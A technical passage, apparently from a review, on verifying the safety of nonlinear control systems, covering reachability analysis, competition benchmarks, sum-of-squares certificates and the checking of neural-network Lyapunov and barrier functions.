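The fallback works only if the margin covers the disturbance, and for a nonlinear system the required margin depends on the plan. Add a planned input v and a disturbance w of at most 0.05 to the earlier example:

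- x' = 0.5x − x³ + v + w

If z is the planned state and e = x − z is the error, then e' = 0.5e − (x³ − z³) + w, which contains both the real and the planned state. The filter could follow the set of possible errors with linearisation or Taylor models, but it would have to repeat this for every plan the solver tries.

Methods based on contraction avoid this by finding one bound that holds for all plans in a given range. The slope of 0.5x − x³ is 0.5 − 3x², which lies between −0.58 and 0.5 when x is within 0.6 of zero. Two paths in this range with the same inputs and no disturbance therefore get at least 42 per cent closer at every step. With the disturbance, the new error is at most 0.05 plus 0.58 times the old error, so an error that starts at zero never exceeds 0.05/0.42, or about 0.12. As long as the planner keeps z within 0.48 of zero, the real state stays within 0.6.

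A system is incrementally stable if any two of its paths under the same inputs converge. Many systems need an additional feedback controller to achieve this. Before the system runs, the engineer has to find such a controller and a measure of distance in which all paths approach each other. Ordinary distance often fails, because two paths of a stable system can move apart for a while before they converge. The engineer therefore gives position and speed different weights, which may also vary from state to state, and must then prove that the paths converge at the claimed rate everywhere in the operating range. This search can be difficult for a system with many state variables, but during operation, planning requires at most one extra number per step, the current width of the tube.

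But the tube is wider than it needs to be, because the factor of 0.58 applies only at the edge of the range. If the plan stays near 0.41, where the slope is almost zero, the error never gets much larger than 0.05, but the planner still reserves a margin of 0.12.

The same type of bound exists for systems whose paths do not converge. Liu and colleagues assume that one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most a factor L, a Lipschitz constant. They describe methods based on such constants as flexible and efficient enough for large deterministic systems. If L is greater than 1, however, the bound grows exponentially; at L = 1.1, it grows 117-fold in 50 steps.

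### Linear, nonlinear and neural-network systems in ARCH-COMP

CORA and JuliaReach took part in three categories of the 2026 competition, which allows a rough comparison. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear category. The other two cover nonlinear systems and systems controlled by a neural network. The table gives run times for some of the benchmarks.

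| Category | Benchmark | State variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Heat in a block | 125,000 | 1,193 s | 3,180 s |
| Linear | Randomly generated system | 5,000 | 27 s | not solved |
| Linear | Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | 27 s | 1.8 s |
| Nonlinear | Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | 37 s | 61 s |
| Nonlinear | Enzyme model, largest box | 7 | 248 s | 0.9 s |
| Nonlinear | Car with its reference path | 10 | 152 s | 32 s |
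| Nonlinear | Power grid | 15 | 299 s | not supported |
| Neural network | Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | not proved |
| Neural network | Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | not proved |

In the heat benchmark, each state variable is the temperature at one point of a grid inside a block. CORA needed 22 seconds for 8,000 variables and 20 minutes for 125,000, and neither CORA nor JuliaReach solved the version with a million. JuliaReach's figure for 125,000 is for an easier check, which covers only fixed moments, not the time between them. JuliaReach also simplifies the car benchmark by treating the disturbances as unknown constants, whereas the benchmark lets them vary over time.

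Six programs took part in the nonlinear category, where the systems had 2 to 15 state variables. Only CORA solved the largest, a power grid that also had 27 algebraic equations. It bounded the linearisation error by dividing the model into two subsystems, an idea specific to this application. DynIbex simulated only half a second of the required five.

When the controller is a neural network, the program must also bound the network's output over the whole set of states each time the controller acts. The networks in the competition were small, with at most a thousand neurons, but JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after its developers made the starting range of each uncertain variable 100 times narrower. In a benchmark with a pole balanced on a cart, where the controller acts 500 times in ten seconds, CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the starting range of every variable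 to 40 per cent of its original width.

Spacecraft docking has only four state variables and linear dynamics, yet no program could verify it for the full set of starting states. The set of states CORA computed grew extremely large, although its simulations looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target. This limit is nonlinear in the state variables because speed and distance are each the square root of a sum of squares.

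How hard a controller is to verify can depend as much on how the network was trained as on the system it controls. One benchmark includes two controllers for the same four-variable robot, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the first, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

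The gap between 125,000 and 15 state variables does not show how much harder nonlinear systems are to analyse, because participants chose the benchmarks separately for each category. The 2026 nonlinear category had no problem with thousands of variables, so the programs were not tested at that size. The heat benchmark is also unusually well suited to large calculations, because each temperature directly affects only its neighbours and the safety condition concerns a single point. Developers also usually adjust their programs by hand for each benchmark, except for the random linear systems, which the organisers generate on the server and the developers do not see in advance.

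The spacecraft rendezvous comes closest to a direct comparison, because the linear version approximates the nonlinear one. CORA took 27 seconds for the linear version and 37 for the nonlinear one, while JuliaReach took 1.8 and 61 seconds. But the conditions differ here too, because the nonlinear version starts with uncertain speeds as well as positions and covers 200 minutes instead of 300.

The method can also matter more than the number of variables. A program called PRoTECT searches for a function of the state that proves no path can reach the unsafe region, rather than following sets. It proved the enzyme model safe for all time in 4.4 seconds for each of the three starting boxes.

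Each of these benchmarks tests whether a fixed controller is safe from one given starting set. A learner would need a new check each time it changed its policy. CORA took 33 seconds to check five seconds of quadrotor flight, which would be practical between flights but too slow at every control step.

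## Computing the whole safe region of a nonlinear system

A safe region depends on the model, the constraints and the disturbance bound, but not on the learned policy. If an engineer computes the region in advance, the learner can change its policy without a new check. For nonlinear systems, there are two main ways to compute it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the largest safe region on a grid of states. Sum-of-squares programming searches for a polynomial that proves some region safe, usually a smaller one.

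### A game between controller and disturbance

Fisac and colleagues' drone switches to its backup controller based on V(x), the drone's smallest future margin to the constraints. V(x) is computed using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, starting from the present margin, l(x). For the drone, l(x) is the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is closer, and it is negative outside the constraints.

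*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation as a game in which the controller tries to raise the smallest margin and the disturbance tries to lower it. The disturbance has a small advantage because it may depend on the input at the same instant. Real wind does not react to the motors, but the guarantee has to cover every possible gust, including the worst one for the chosen input.

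A program computes V backwards from the end of a time horizon, where V equals l. One short step earlier, the value at each state x is the smaller of the current margin l(x) and the highest value of V that the controller can guarantee at the next state against every disturbance within the bound. The program repeats this update over all states until V stops changing.

In one example, the drone is half a metre above the floor and falling at 4 m/s, so its present margin is 0.5. Full thrust gives it a net upward acceleration of 9.8 m/s² when there is no disturbance. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the first four sweeps lower V at this state to 0.15, −0.10, −0.26 and −0.32, and later sweeps don't change it. Even with the best control, the drone would need 0.32 metres more height to stop before hitting the floor. A disturbance of up to 2 m/s² lowers the final value to −0.53.

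As the time step shrinks to zero, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

- min { l(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∂V/∂x · f(x,u,d) } = 0

Here f is the rate of change of the state under input u and disturbance d. The first term keeps V from exceeding the present margin. Where V is below that margin, the second term must be zero, so V stays constant along a path on which control and disturbance are both optimal. If a safe region exists, V inside it stops changing with t once the horizon is long enough.

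### Curvature is cheap on a grid, dimension is not

At each grid point, the program estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring points and then picks the best input and the worst disturbance. This takes almost no computation for the drone, because thrust affects only the vertical speed. The best command is full thrust if V rises with vertical speed and zero thrust if it falls. The worst disturbance has the opposite sign to the slope of V with respect to vertical speed.

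The program evaluates f at one state at a time, so the curvature of f makes little difference. It never has to bound a linearisation error over a whole set, the step that made the sets in the enzyme and oscillator benchmarks grow too large. It also stores a number for every point, so the safe region can have any shape, including one with holes or separate pieces.

The safe region of a nonlinear system with two state variables is therefore easy to compute. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved the equation for a vehicle drifting in a wind that varied from place to place. This took 14 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, using a grid of 200 by 200 points.

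Computing V is difficult because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis and 8 bytes per point, storing V takes 8 megabytes for three state variables, 800 megabytes for four and 8 terabytes for six. For twelve, as in Zhou and colleagues' quadcopter, it would take 8 trillion terabytes. This growth, called the curse of dimensionality, would be the same if the dynamics were linear.

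A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, because the calculation becomes unstable if information crosses more than about one cell per step. With six variables, halving the grid spacing gives 64 times as many points and twice as many steps, so the total work grows by a factor of 128.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, put the limit for computing safe sets at three or four state variables. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, extended their software to six state variables, which they consider the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Their six-variable example, an underwater vehicle following a planned path, took 24 hours with only 25 points per axis. If an axis covers ten metres, those points are about 40 centimetres apart.

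Graphics processors have since made small problems much faster to solve. By their measurements, Weekly and Bayen can solve a three-variable pursuit problem with 51 points per axis 112 times a second, so a robot could recompute its safe region during operation whenever the disturbance bound changes. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51. They acknowledge that the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even with 31 points per axis and 4 bytes per point, a twelve-variable problem would need about 3 million terabytes of memory.

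A grid also gives only an approximation of V, which approaches the true function as the grid becomes finer. In the four-variable problem, the size of the unsafe set differed by about 7 per cent between Weekly and Bayen's program and an established one. The difference fell below 1 per cent once both programs used the same treatment of the grid's edge and the same numerical smoothing. The label contains no probability, but near the boundary it can depend on such numerical settings.

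A designer can allow for this by switching to the backup controller slightly early, for example when V falls to 0.1. Fisac and colleagues prove that the states where V is at least 0.1, or any other non-negative number, also form a safe region, so the backup controller can keep the system there.

### Splitting the system into smaller ones

Some systems consist of loosely connected parts, and a program can then solve several small problems instead of a large one. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, use the example of a car that drives at a constant speed v and can only steer:

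- rate of change of x = v·cos θ
- rate of change of y = v·sin θ
- rate of change of the heading θ = turn rate

The rates of change of the x and y positions depend only on the heading, θ. The car model therefore splits into two overlapping subsystems, one with x and θ and the other with y and θ. The future of each subsystem depends only on its own variables and the input. With 251 points per axis, the full grid has almost 16 million points, and the direct calculation took about 80 minutes. The two smaller grids have 126,000 points in total and took about 30 seconds. The combined result was indistinguishable from the direct one.

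Whether the results can be combined depends on the constraints. The car misses a square obstacle, for example, if it is far enough away in either the x or the y direction, so a steering command that works for one subsystem is enough. A collision at a given moment is unavoidable only if it is unavoidable in both subsystems.

Now suppose the car must stay inside a square room, so it has to respect the x and y limits together. The x subsystem may be safe only if the car turns left, and the y subsystem only if it turns right. In that case the car can't avoid leaving the room, even though each subsystem is safe on its own. Combining the two results would then label an unsafe state safe, which is the dangerous kind of error.

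The memory needed for a grid is manageable if the system splits into smaller subsystems that share no inputs. A common ten-variable model of a quadrotor near hover splits this way into two sideways motions with four variables each and a vertical motion with two. With 100 points per axis, the three grids have about 200 million points in total, while a single grid would have 10²⁰.

The car hits the obstacle only if it is within the x range and the y range at the same moment, so the program also has to combine the subsystems separately for each moment and then merge the results. Chen and colleagues also show that if a disturbance acts on several subsystems at once, the method still works in many cases but gives a conservative result.

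When a system has no such structure, an engineer can cut a connection and treat the missing variable as a disturbance, which makes the computed safe region smaller. For linear systems, Bansal and colleagues describe a formula that computes V at a single state by solving an optimisation problem, without a grid. Later methods, which Weekly and Bayen review, extend this approach to nonlinear systems by treating the linearisation error as an additional worst-case disturbance. Other researchers train neural networks to approximate V, but the result is harder to certify.

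### Proving a region safe with one function

A certificate describes the whole region with a formula instead of a grid. One kind is a Lyapunov function W, which is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along the system's paths. If the decrease holds wherever W ≤ c, no path can leave that set of states, because W would have to rise. If every state in the set also satisfies the constraints, the set is a safe region.

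A barrier function B is negative in every forbidden state, and wherever B is zero, some permitted input keeps it from falling, whatever the disturbance. The states where B is zero or more therefore form a safe region, even if the system never settles. PRoTECT, the program that proved the enzyme model safe, searches for a barrier function of this type for systems without inputs.

A stable linear system always has a quadratic Lyapunov function. If the state x changes at rate Ax, where A is a matrix, the function can be written as W = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix, and its rate of change is xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. Finding a P that makes W positive and its rate of change negative is a convex program, because both conditions are linear in P. With twelve state variables, P has only 78 distinct entries. If A is known, solving the linear equation AᵀP + PA = −I is enough, where I is the identity matrix,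 and a laptop can do this for a thousand variables within seconds. The resulting safe region is an ellipsoid, which may be much smaller than the largest safe region.

A nonlinear system may need a polynomial of higher degree. Consider a system with one state variable:

- rate of change of x = −x + x³

It settles at zero from any start between −1 and 1, and diverges from any start further out. With W = x², the rate at which W falls is 2x²(1 − x²). To prove that W never rises while x² is at most 0.8, one can rewrite this rate as

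- 2x²(1 − x²) = 2x²·(0.8 − x²) + 0.4x²

The terms 2x² and 0.4x² are never negative, and 0.8 − x² is not negative in the chosen region. The same argument works for every limit below 1, so this certificate can cover any closed interval inside the true region of attraction.

### How a computer finds the squares

With more variables, the computer has to find the squares. It lists all monomials (products of powers of the variables) up to half the polynomial's degree. For x⁴ − x² + 1, these are 1, x and x². It then looks for a symmetric matrix with one row per monomial. Each entry multiplies the product of two monomials, and the resulting terms must add up to the polynomial. Several matrices give the same polynomial, because x² is both x times x and 1 times x². The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when one of these matrices has no negative eigenvalue. In this example, a suitable matrix gives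 (x² − 1)² + x².

The search for this matrix is a semidefinite program, which is a convex problem. It remains convex if the coefficients of W are also unknown, as long as the region in which W must decrease is fixed. If the program also has to find the region or a controller, unknowns multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex. The usual approach is to hold one group of unknowns fixed while solving for the other, and then swap. This can produce a smaller region than necessary.

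For a polynomial of degree 6, the matrix has 10 rows with two variables, 84 with six and 455 with twelve. The program must also match every coefficient of the polynomial, and there are 28 with two variables and 18,564 with twelve. A standard solver builds a table with one row and one column per coefficient, which takes about 2.8 gigabytes for twelve variables and more than 400 gigabytes for twenty. At a fixed degree, however, these sizes grow only polynomially with the number of variables, much more slowly than the size of a grid.

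Zhou and colleagues write that reachability analysis and sum-of-squares programming both become computationally difficult above six dimensions. This is a fair description of reachability analysis on a grid, but the limit for sum-of-squares programming also depends on the polynomial degree. PRoTECT, for example, easily handled the seven-variable enzyme model.

The method also requires polynomial dynamics, so an engineer has to approximate or re-express the sines and cosines in a robot's equations. An approximation adds an error that the proof must cover. The solver can also reject a valid certificate, because some polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative but are not sums of squares. A higher degree may solve this problem, but it makes the matrix larger.

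Wabersich and Zeilinger note that certificates often cover only a small area around the point where the engineer linearised the system. Their method enlarges this area by finding, at each state, the plan with the smallest total constraint violation and applying the existing barrier function only to the last planned state. This smallest total is zero wherever a plan without violations exists. They prove that it decreases from step to step in a surrounding region, so it acts as a barrier function with its sign reversed. If an unexpected gust pushes the system out of the safe region, the controller can bring it back. But the method requires solving a nonconvex planning problem at every step.

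### Cheaper tests for sums of squares

Ahmadi and Majumdar proposed two ways to avoid the semidefinite program. The first, DSOS, allows only squares of a single monomial and squares of the sum or difference of two monomials, each multiplied by a non-negative number. For example, (x² − 1)² + x² qualifies. This restriction requires each diagonal entry of the matrix to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Checking this takes only a linear program.

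SDSOS also allows the two monomials in a square to have different coefficients, so it accepts (2x − y)², which DSOS rejects. It leads to a second-order cone program, which is harder to solve than a linear program but usually much easier than a semidefinite one. Both tests reject (x + y + z)² because it is the square of a sum of three monomials.

A polynomial that passes either test is a sum of squares, so the safety proof is as strong as before. However, the tests exclude some valid certificates, so the computed safe region may be smaller. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates, since a change of variables can turn x + y + z into a single variable.

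In 2014, Majumdar, Ahmadi and Tedrake used these tests to compute a region of attraction for a system with 22 state variables and to design a balancing controller for a humanoid robot model with 30. On problems small enough to compare with full sum-of-squares programming, they found that the results could be nearly as good. These are deterministic certificates for nonlinear models with far more than six variables, but they concern behaviour around a resting state, where a low-degree polynomial is most likely to work.

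### What no algorithm can do

Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. In 2012, Ahmadi proved that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for systems whose equations contain only terms of degree three. A system is asymptotically stable if paths that start near the resting state stay near it and converge to it. NP-hard means that an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which no such algorithm is known. "Strongly" means that this holds even if all coefficients are small whole numbers. For linear systems, searching for a quadratic Lyapunov function decides asymptotic stability in polynomial time.

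Ahmadi also showed that stable cubic systems in two variables can require polynomial Lyapunov functions of arbitrarily high degree. Nonlinearity can therefore make a sum-of-squares search fail even in two dimensions, where a grid takes little computation.

In 2013, Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake extended the hardness results to several related questions, including whether a ball is forward invariant under polynomial dynamics. A path can leave the ball only where its velocity points outwards. With cubic dynamics, the outward part of the velocity is a polynomial of degree four, and deciding whether such a polynomial is positive anywhere is NP-hard. Sum-of-squares programming instead checks an easier condition that is sufficient for invariance. The 2013 results also cover linear dynamics, for which it is NP-hard to decide whether a set defined by a polynomial of degree four is invariant. Linear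 systems are easy partly because engineers can choose ellipsoids or flat-sided sets instead.

For some systems, no algorithm can answer the safety question, however long it runs. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli studied systems in which flat boundaries divide the state space into regions and the velocity is constant within each region. They proved in 1995 that an algorithm can decide whether such a system ever gets from one flat-sided set to another if it has two state variables, but that no algorithm can do so in general if it has three or more. With three variables, the system can simulate a computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of the coordinates. An algorithm that decided what the system can reach could therefore decide whether any given program eventually stops, and no such algorithm exists. The paths in these systems consist of straight lines, so the difficulty comes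 from the switching between regions rather than from curvature.

In the same year, Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya found a similar limit for machines that combine a finite number of modes with clocks. An algorithm can decide which modes such a machine can reach if every clock runs at a constant rate and the machine can change it only by resetting it. The question becomes undecidable if the machine can also pause and restart even one clock.

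All these theorems concern complete methods, which must give the correct answer for every system in a class. A safety estimate need not be complete, because it can label a state unsafe whenever it finds no proof of safety. The undecidability proofs also rely on unlimited time and on the exact digits of coordinates, which the smallest disturbance would change. In 2014, Gao, Kong, Chen and Clarke showed that bounded-time reachability is decidable for a wide class of nonlinear systems with switching if the algorithm may also answer "unsafe" when a perturbation of a chosen small size would make the system unsafe.

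The NP-hardness results concern how computation time grows with the number of variables. For a system with two variables, an algorithm can decide whether a ball is invariant in time polynomial in the degree of the equations.

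## Neural networks as safety certificates, and how they are checked

Sum-of-squares programming finds only polynomial certificates, and some stable systems have none. In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published an example with two state variables, x and y:

- rate of change of x = −x + x·y
- rate of change of y = −y

At least one nonlinear system has been proved to converge to zero from every starting state even though no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. Neural networks can take shapes that polynomials cannot, so researchers train them to serve as Lyapunov or barrier functions, then use a computer to prove that the trained network meets the conditions at every state in a region. This gives a deterministic safety estimate for a nonlinear system, with a proof that uses the nonlinear equations rather than a linear model. It is probably the strongest challenge to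 the claim that deterministic estimates are usually confined to linear systems.

### Training on counterexamples

Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, the function V = |x| + |y| is already a small network with four units. It is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. To be a Lyapunov function, it must also fall along every path. In the example, V changes at the rate

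- |x|·(y − 1) − |y|

Suppose an engineer wants V to fall at every state with x and y between −10 and 10. V falls near zero, but at x = y = 3 it rises at a rate of 3. The engineer adds this counterexample to the training data and retrains, which changes the weights, say to V = |x| + 3|y|. V now falls at that state but rises at a rate of 60 at x = y = 10. Another round gives V = |x| + 10|y|, which has no counterexample. When y is above 1, x adds at most 10(y − 1) to the rate and y subtracts 10y. When y is 1 or less, neither variable adds to the rate.

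This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) automates it. The program trains a network on sampled states, with penalties if V is not zero at the resting state, not positive elsewhere, or not falling. A verifier then checks the whole box, and the program adds any counterexamples to the training data for the next round. An early candidate for the example system, with eight units, divided the box into 16 pieces and violated the conditions in ten of them. With two layers of eight units, the loop produced a valid network in 8.3 seconds.

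A full check in every round can take too long for larger systems. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, replace it during training with a faster search that starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that most steeply increases the violation. The verifier runs only after training, when this search no longer finds counterexamples. Yang and colleagues train the controller together with the certificate, so the learner can also change the system's behaviour to make the proof possible.

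### From a checked box to a safe region

V = |x| + 10|y| decreases everywhere in the box, but the box is not a safe region. At x = y = 10, x grows at a rate of 90, so the system immediately leaves the box and enters states that the proof does not cover.

The usual solution is to take the largest set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the box. Here that is V ≤ 10, a thin diamond that covers 5 per cent of the box. Yang and colleagues let the set extend to the edge of the box wherever the system cannot leave. In the example, the system does not move outwards at x = 10 or x = −10 as long as y is at most 1. One can therefore use V ≤ 20, cut off at the sides of the box, which covers 15 per cent of the box with the same certificate.

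For each state in the box, their verifier checks that either V is at or above the chosen limit, or V falls and the next state is still in the box. This also makes training easier, because V no longer has to fall in parts of the box outside the safe region. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the older requirement made training impossible because the search always found new counterexamples.

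The distinction also matters when comparing results. Yarbrough and colleagues report the box in which the Lyapunov conditions hold, but the safe region that follows from these conditions may be much smaller.

At every point in the safe region, including its boundary, a barrier network B is zero or more, and some permitted input must keep B from falling faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as B does. A safety filter can use this region with any learned policy, whereas the Lyapunov networks of Yang and colleagues and of Yarbrough and colleagues each apply to one fixed controller.

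### Deciding the formula directly

The verifier has to cover infinitely many states. One option is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing equations and inequalities has a solution. The engineer gives it the formula "there is a state in the box at which the conditions fail". If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid.

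FOSSIL, a widely used program for training certificates, works this way. In the version that Yarbrough and colleagues tested, the network's units square their inputs, so the network is a polynomial, and a solver called dReal checks it. dReal can handle sines and exponentials but allows a small numerical error. Near the resting state, V and its rate of change both approach zero, so even a tiny error can look like a violation. FOSSIL therefore leaves a neighbourhood of that state, with a radius of about 0.0001, out of the check. Yarbrough and colleagues' own program also needs to leave out a neighbourhood, but only within a millionth of the resting state.

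SMT solvers slow down as the formula grows, and a formula that combines a controller, a certificate and the equations of motion can be very long. The solvers also make little use of graphics processors, which can do thousands of similar calculations at once.

### Bounding a network over a box

The alternative is to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the quantity that must be positive. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the most prominent program that does this. The program breaks the controller, the model and the certificate into simple operations, such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs, and bounds each one above and below by linear functions.

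Suppose the verifier must prove that the following function is positive for every x from 0 to 1:

- F(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − x + 0.6

The true minimum of F is 0.1, at x = 0.5. The simplest bound treats the terms separately. The ReLU is never below 0 and −x is never below −1, so F is at least −0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to show that F is positive.

The two terms reach their lowest values at different x, and the simple bound ignores this, just as conservative linearisation does. A linear bound keeps x in the formula. The input to the ReLU, 2x − 1, runs from −1 to 1. Over this range, the ReLU lies above every line s·(2x − 1) with a slope factor s between 0 and 1, and below the line that joins its two end values, which here is simply x. With s = 0.5, the lower line is x − 0.5. Adding the remaining terms gives

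- F(x) ≥ (x − 0.5) − x + 0.6 = 0.1

The x cancels, and the proof is complete. With s = 0 or s = 1, the bound would again be −0.4, so the program adjusts the slopes to find the best bound. In a larger network, the program works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight, until only the state variables remain. This backward pass takes about as long as computing a training gradient.

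In a network with many units, the slopes are rarely tight for all of them at once. If the bound is inconclusive, the program splits the box and bounds F on each part, a procedure called branch-and-bound. In the example, splitting at x = 0.5 would work even with s = 0. On the left half the ReLU is always 0, so F = 0.6 − x, and on the right half it is 2x − 1, so F = x − 0.4. F is therefore at least 0.1 on both halves. The program splits a box along its longest side or along the variable that affects the bound most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

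Before attempting a proof, the program runs a quick gradient search for a counterexample, because one violating state is enough to reject the certificate. If neither the search nor the proof succeeds within the time limit, the program returns "unknown".

### Barrier networks with smooth units

For a barrier function in continuous time, the verifier must also bound the network's slope and the product of that slope and the system's rate of change. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) derives linear bounds for both. The method approximates the dynamics with a linear function plus a bounded remainder, and divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. When the bounds for a piece are inconclusive, the program cuts the piece across its longest edge. Most cuts occur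 where B or the condition on its rate of change is close to zero.

The networks used smooth units, which Vertovec and colleagues found to give the largest safe regions. On identical networks, the new method took 1.7 seconds in one case and 5.8 seconds in another, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal. dReal ran out of time in two other cases, which the new method finished in 25 and 145 seconds, even though it ran on an ordinary graphics card with six gigabytes of memory.

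The hardest case took 36 minutes and about 3 million pieces. The easiest needed only 1,432 pieces, though both networks had two layers of 64 units. The amount of computation therefore depends heavily on the system and on how narrowly the certificate meets its conditions, as well as on the size of the network.

### Cutting the box where the network bends

If a network uses ReLU units, a verifier can divide the state space along the network's kinks, where units switch on or off. Within each piece, called an activation region, the same units are on and the network is a linear function plus a constant. For example, V = |x| + 10|y| has four activation regions, one for each combination of the signs of x and y.

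Yarbrough and colleagues list all activation regions in the box by starting in one and crossing its sides into the neighbouring ones. V is linear within each region, so the program only needs to check that V is positive at the corners (apart from the resting state). The slope of V is also constant within each region, so when the program checks that V falls, the only nonlinearity comes from the dynamics, which it bounds with branch-and-bound. The regions are independent, so processors can check them in parallel.

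*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) brought exact checking to barrier networks. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) note in *SEEV* that such methods must list every activation region near the boundary of the safe region, which takes a great deal of computation. They add a training penalty that reduces the number of these regions, making the network easier to check. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for validity, so its algorithm can prove a certificate valid or invalid.

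Exact checking is still hard in the worst case. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov network is co-NP-complete. A single state can be enough to refute a bad certificate, but no known algorithm can confirm every good one in polynomial time.

### Systems and run times

The table lists some of the systems for which the two groups proved a Lyapunov network valid. The times cover only the final check, not training.

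| System | Variables in the proof | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Yang and colleagues | 33 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | Yang and colleagues | 94 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Yang and colleagues | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, with lidar | 8 | Yang and colleagues | 8.9 hours |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | Yarbrough and colleagues | 6.5 s |
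| Robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | Yarbrough and colleagues | 143 s |
| Spread of an infection | 10 | Yarbrough and colleagues | about 3 s |

The quadrotor with lidar is the most demanding of these. It has no direct measurement of its state, so a second network estimates the state from six distance measurements, each cut off at five metres. The proof treats the estimation errors as extra variables. Sum-of-squares programming could not handle this system directly because the cut-off measurements are not polynomials.

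Yang and colleagues show their safe regions as two-dimensional slices. For the pendulum and a path-following vehicle, the regions contain those of all the earlier neural methods they compare against. In Yarbrough and colleagues' box for the robot arm, each joint can be up to 22.5 degrees from its resting position. Training and checking took 53 minutes for the arm, and the final network had 3,010 activation regions. Yarbrough and colleagues also had α,β-CROWN check the finished certificate as a single problem, but it did not finish within an hour.

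The infection model has the most variables but is much easier than you would expect from its size. Each variable is the infection level, between 0 and 1, at one point of a network, and there is no controller. If low levels of infection die out by themselves, a suitably weighted sum of the levels is already a Lyapunov function, so a neural network is hardly necessary. The trained neural network had 24 units, which could in principle be on or off in more than 16 million combinations, but only 107 activation regions occurred in the box. Yarbrough and colleagues ran FOSSIL for comparison, and it solved the version with three variables in 2.6 seconds but timed out after an hour with eight or more.

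The largest proof for a controlled system therefore covers eight variables, which is more than a grid can usually handle but fewer than the 12 of Zhou and colleagues' quadcopter. The less computationally demanding sum-of-squares tests handled a model with 30 variables, but only for balancing around a resting state. Neural certificates thus extend deterministic proofs to more complicated dynamics and sensors, but not yet to more variables.

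### More variables, more boxes

When branch-and-bound has to split along every axis, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a grid. In practice, programs use far fewer boxes because they split only where necessary, but the reduction depends on the problem.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) limits how sharply the network can curve, which gives tighter bounds over each box and shortens the check. The paper tests this method on six systems but concludes that the computation still grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can eventually become impractical. It suggests dividing large systems into smaller parts, as engineers do for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

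### The proof covers the model

The verifier checks a set of equations, so its proof applies to a real machine only if the equations describe that machine well enough. Yang and colleagues' output-feedback proofs assume exact equations and allow uncertainty only in the starting conditions. A gust of wind or a noisy lidar reading could therefore push the real quadrotor out of the region.

A verifier can treat a bounded disturbance, such as wind or model error, as an additional input. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a suitable condition. Suppose V falls by at least 10 per cent per step without a disturbance, and the disturbance can add at most b. Then the system can't leave the set V ≤ c as long as b is at most a tenth of c, because V can reach at most 0.9c + 0.1c in one step. The verifier has to prove the condition for every combination of state and disturbance in the box.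 For the quadrotor with lidar, a two-component wind force would raise the number of dimensions from eight to ten.

The proof also relies on the software that produced it. Yang and colleagues compared their verifier with an earlier one and found that the earlier one had skipped parts of the box for an aircraft with six state variables. After its developers corrected the mistake, the earlier verifier could no longer verify that system.

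### When the search finds nothing

If training never produces a valid certificate, the system may still be safe. Training may have failed because the network was too small, the training stopped too early, or the box was too large. An "unknown" result from the verifier also leaves open whether the system is safe.

The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong certificate, is more dangerous, and even a long search for counterexamples can fail to prevent it. One late candidate for the robot arm violated the Lyapunov conditions in only one activation region. Yarbrough and colleagues' program found the violation in 13 seconds, but α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck, another leading verifier, found nothing within its one-hour limit.

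## Safe regions from Gaussian process models

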